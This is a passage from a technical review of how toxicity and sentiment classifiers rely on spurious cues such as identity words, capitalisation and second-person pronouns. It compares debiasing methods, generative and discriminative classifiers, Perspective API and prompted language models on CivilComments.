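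Moving to a different website can hurt a classifier's performance more than reversing a cue. When Surana took a classifier trained on CivilComments and tested it on HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, its AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.564, close to guessing. Part of the drop comes from the labels, because HateXplain separates hate speech from offensive posts, and Surana counted only hate speech as toxic. Surana tested only standard training, so the result doesn't show whether a debiased classifier would have transferred better.

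### Removing some cues and leaving others

Real comments contain many cues, and developers usually know only some of them. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi analyses what happens when they correct only those. The analysis uses a linear model in which every cue adds a fixed amount of evidence for one label, independently of the other cues. The classifier gets an example right if

$$s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{helpful cues}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading cues}} s_j > 0,$$

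where $s_{\text{core}}$ is the strength of the genuine evidence and $s_j$ is the strength of cue $j$. Correcting a cue removes its term from the sum.

Suppose a reviewer pans a horror film by Spielberg. The reviewer's opinion counts 2 towards "negative", the name "Spielberg" counts 2.5 towards "positive", and the word "horror" counts 1 towards "negative". The total is 2 − 2.5 + 1 = 0.5 towards "negative", so the classifier is right. If developers remove the influence of "horror", the total falls to −0.5 and the classifier gets the review wrong. The classifier relies on "Spielberg" as much as before, but it has lost a cue that partly offset the name.

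Alavi proves that in this model the lowest accuracy over all combinations of cues never falls when developers correct one more cue. In the example, the classifier was already wrong about negative reviews of Spielberg's romantic films, where both cues mislead, so the lowest accuracy doesn't fall. This guarantee doesn't extend to the 16 groups of CivilComments, which separate comments by identity only. Each group mixes comments where other cues, such as insults or the word "you", help the classifier with comments where they mislead it. Correcting a cue could therefore lower a group's accuracy, and if that group is the weakest, worst-group accuracy would fall. Even correcting every cue may not be enough, because toxic comments are scarce and the classifier would still lean towards "non-toxic".

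In simulations, the theory correctly predicted the direction of changes in group accuracy in 99.4% of cases. But when only half of the training examples had edited cues, just 35% of the predicted losses occurred, because the classifier still relied partly on those cues. Alavi's tests with deep networks use images, so the size of the effect in text classifiers is unknown. The assumption of independent cues also matters, because a retrained classifier can shift weight from a deleted word to phrases that often appear with it.

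### Classifiers that model the whole text

BERT classifiers are discriminative, which means that they learn the probability of a label given the text. A generative classifier instead learns how likely a text is under each label. It then picks the label that makes the text most likely, after allowing for how common the label is:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y\; P(y)\prod_{i} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, y).$$

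For text, this requires a language model that is given the label first and then predicts each token $x_i$ in turn. To classify a comment, developers run the model on it once with "toxic" in front and once with "non-toxic", then compare the two scores.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argue in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that generative training protects a classifier against spurious cues. A discriminative classifier can stop learning once a cue explains most labels, but a generative one has to predict every word, so it must also learn the genuine evidence. They trained all their models from scratch. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 61.4% for the generative classifier, 53.3% for standard training, 55.6% for JTT and 58.1% for class-balanced retraining of the last layer. On Waterbirds, the generative classifier beat standard training by 47 points.

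Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, start from the same premise and reach the opposite conclusion. If a model has to explain every word, it also has to learn every cue that goes with the label. They compared BERT with a generative GPT-2 and with two hybrids. The hybrids train on text and label together, as generative models do, but predict the label directly from the text. One is a GPT-2 that reads the text first and then predicts the label, and the other is a BERT-style model that fills in a hidden label. These are the CivilComments results:

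| Model | Average, trained from scratch | Worst group, trained from scratch | Average, pretrained | Worst group, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.9% | 42.2% | 93.0% | 44.8% |
| Generative GPT-2 | 90.0% | 36.7% | 88.3% | 32.8% |
| Hybrid GPT-2 | 92.1% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 40.6% |
| Hybrid BERT-style model | 92.1% | 44.2% | 92.5% | 50.0% |

The generative model has the lowest worst-group accuracy in both columns, but the order of the others depends on pretraining. All the results come from one random seed.

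Class imbalance may explain much of the contradiction between the two studies. The smallest generative model that Kasa and colleagues trained had an average accuracy of 88.6% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. A program that called every comment non-toxic would get almost exactly the same scores, though they describe the result as a complete failure on the hardest demographic subgroup. The generative classifier of Li and colleagues flagged too many comments instead. Its average accuracy was only 79.8%, so it must have flagged at least about a tenth of the harmless comments, even if it missed every toxic one. Li and colleagues chose their models by class-balanced accuracy, while Kasa and colleagues used a measure that gives the common label more weight. A fair comparison would have both kinds of classifier flag the same share of comments.

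Kasa and colleagues have stronger evidence from tests without this imbalance. In one, they used a language model to rewrite short film-review sentences, mostly turning positive ones into the slang of young internet users and negative ones into Shakespearean English. When 90% of the sentences followed this pattern, BERT and the generative GPT-2 were both about 90% accurate overall, but worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and near zero for GPT-2. This cue is particularly harmful to a generative classifier because style changes most of the words in a sentence, and a generative score adds up the evidence from every word. An identity mention is often a single word and should affect the score less.

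### Llama and Gemma with planted cues

More recent language models also learn planted cues when developers fine-tune them as classifiers. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters, on short film-review sentences. One cue was capitalisation, with negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case. The other was a prefix, "Speaker 1" for positive sentences and "Speaker 2" for negative ones.

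With the capitalisation cue in 99% of 2,000 training sentences, accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 93.2% to 49.0% for Llama and from 91.8% to 60.2% for Gemma. But the unaltered sentences may also contain the cue, because the dataset, SST-2, usually comes in lower case. If Singh used that version, the cue would have pointed to a positive label in every test sentence.

Singh then compared standard training with JTT and with a new penalty, using 10,000 training sentences. The penalty applies when the model represents the cue and the sentiment along similar directions. The table gives accuracy on unaltered sentences:

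| Cue and model | Standard training | JTT | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation, Llama | 69.6% | 67.9% | 79.6% |
| Capitalisation, Gemma | 61.2% | 62.7% | 71.2% |
| Speaker prefix, Llama | 86.0% | 88.1% | 85.8% |
| Speaker prefix, Gemma | 88.2% | 88.9% | 88.0% |

The best method depends on the cue, even when the models and sentences stay the same. JTT ranks first with the speaker prefix but does little or nothing against capitalisation. Llama's first training run misclassified only 7 of the 10,000 sentences with capitalisation, which left JTT almost nothing to repeat. On CivilComments, JTT has many more examples to repeat because the first model misses nearly all the toxic comments. The penalty improved accuracy by exactly 10.0 points in four separate comparisons, for both models on capitalisation and for both on a cue in sentence pairs. That is an odd coincidence, so the penalty's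 results need replication.

These models are about ten times the size of BERT, but size alone did not protect them. LaBonte and colleagues had already found, with smaller models, that increasing model size improves worst-group accuracy only when the class balancing is suitable.

### A model built for Perspective API

In *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022), Lees, Sorensen and colleagues at Jigsaw tested one of their own models on the WILDS version of CivilComments. They pretrained it on web text and about 4.6 billion messages and comments, then fine-tuned it on labelled comments in many languages and finally on CivilComments. Without any debiasing method, it reached an average accuracy of 94.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 82.6%. They compared the worst-group figure with the 70.0% that Koh and colleagues got with group DRO.

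The two worst-case figures probably don't measure the same thing. Lees and colleagues describe theirs as the lowest accuracy among eight identities, while Koh and colleagues split each identity into toxic and non-toxic comments, which gives 16 groups. Koh and colleagues' detailed results for group DRO with label groups imply a lowest accuracy of about 74.5% over the eight identities without that split, compared with 69.1% over the 16 groups. Jigsaw's model would still be ahead, but by much less than the published comparison suggests. Its accuracy on toxic comments about any one identity could also be low.

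The scores also don't apply to the service that most English-language websites used at the time. In December 2021, Jigsaw introduced a larger version of the model for ten new languages but kept English and the other existing languages on their old models. In tests with artificial sentences, the new design still had a BPSN AUC of 0.5 or lower for the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", a sign of false alarms on harmless mentions.

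Jigsaw stopped accepting new Perspective users in February 2026 and offers no help with moving to another service. Many researchers and websites will therefore replace Perspective with general-purpose language models.

### Language models as toxicity judges

A prompted language model can rely on word cues even though it has not been fitted to CivilComments labels. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) had seven language models judge comments from the original CivilComments data. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged as toxic 12% of the harmless comments without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT also relies on frequent uses of "you".

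Evidence about identity mentions is more mixed. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the sentences compared differed only in the identity mentioned, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Most of the original gap therefore came from other differences between the statements. But differences between groups in how often hate was missed largely remained when the wording was the same.

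A classifier can also have a small gap between groups and still be useless. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) uses earlier tests of 56 language models, most of them now outdated, on 1,000 CivilComments prompts that mention Black people and 1,000 that mention White people. One model from Cohere flagged the two groups of comments at rates only 1.0 percentage point apart, but its accuracy was 29.7%. Since 29.4% of the comments were toxic, the model must have labeled nearly all of them toxic.

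Changing the prompt helps only to a degree. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) found that new prompts corrected well under half of the errors that models made on CivilComments with a basic prompt. Five of the ten kinds of new prompt deliberately used a definition of toxicity that didn't fit the data, so the best prompts may do better than this average. Telling a model to tolerate rude words isn't enough to fix the problem either. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found that about half of the harmless comments that GPT-4o wrongly flagged contained no offensive term.

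None of these studies reports worst-group accuracy on the 16 WILDS groups, so their models cannot be ranked against the debiasing methods. Results from BERT should extend best to language models fine-tuned on CivilComments. These models minimise the same average loss on the same data, in which few comments are labelled toxic, so training favours the same reliance on identity mentions and the same failure to detect some abuse. However, stronger pretraining may reduce the number of comments whose classification depends on those mentions.

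The results are a poorer guide to prompted models, which can flag too many comments rather than too few. Haiku flagged 22% of all comments, while the crowd workers labelled 7.6% toxic, so its worst groups are more likely to be harmless comments. Class balancing addresses the opposite problem by making a BERT classifier flag more comments. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but not the reliance on the cue. When Yue and Vance let each of the seven models flag only as many comments as the crowd had, harmless comments with four or more second-person words were still 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to be flagged as those with none.
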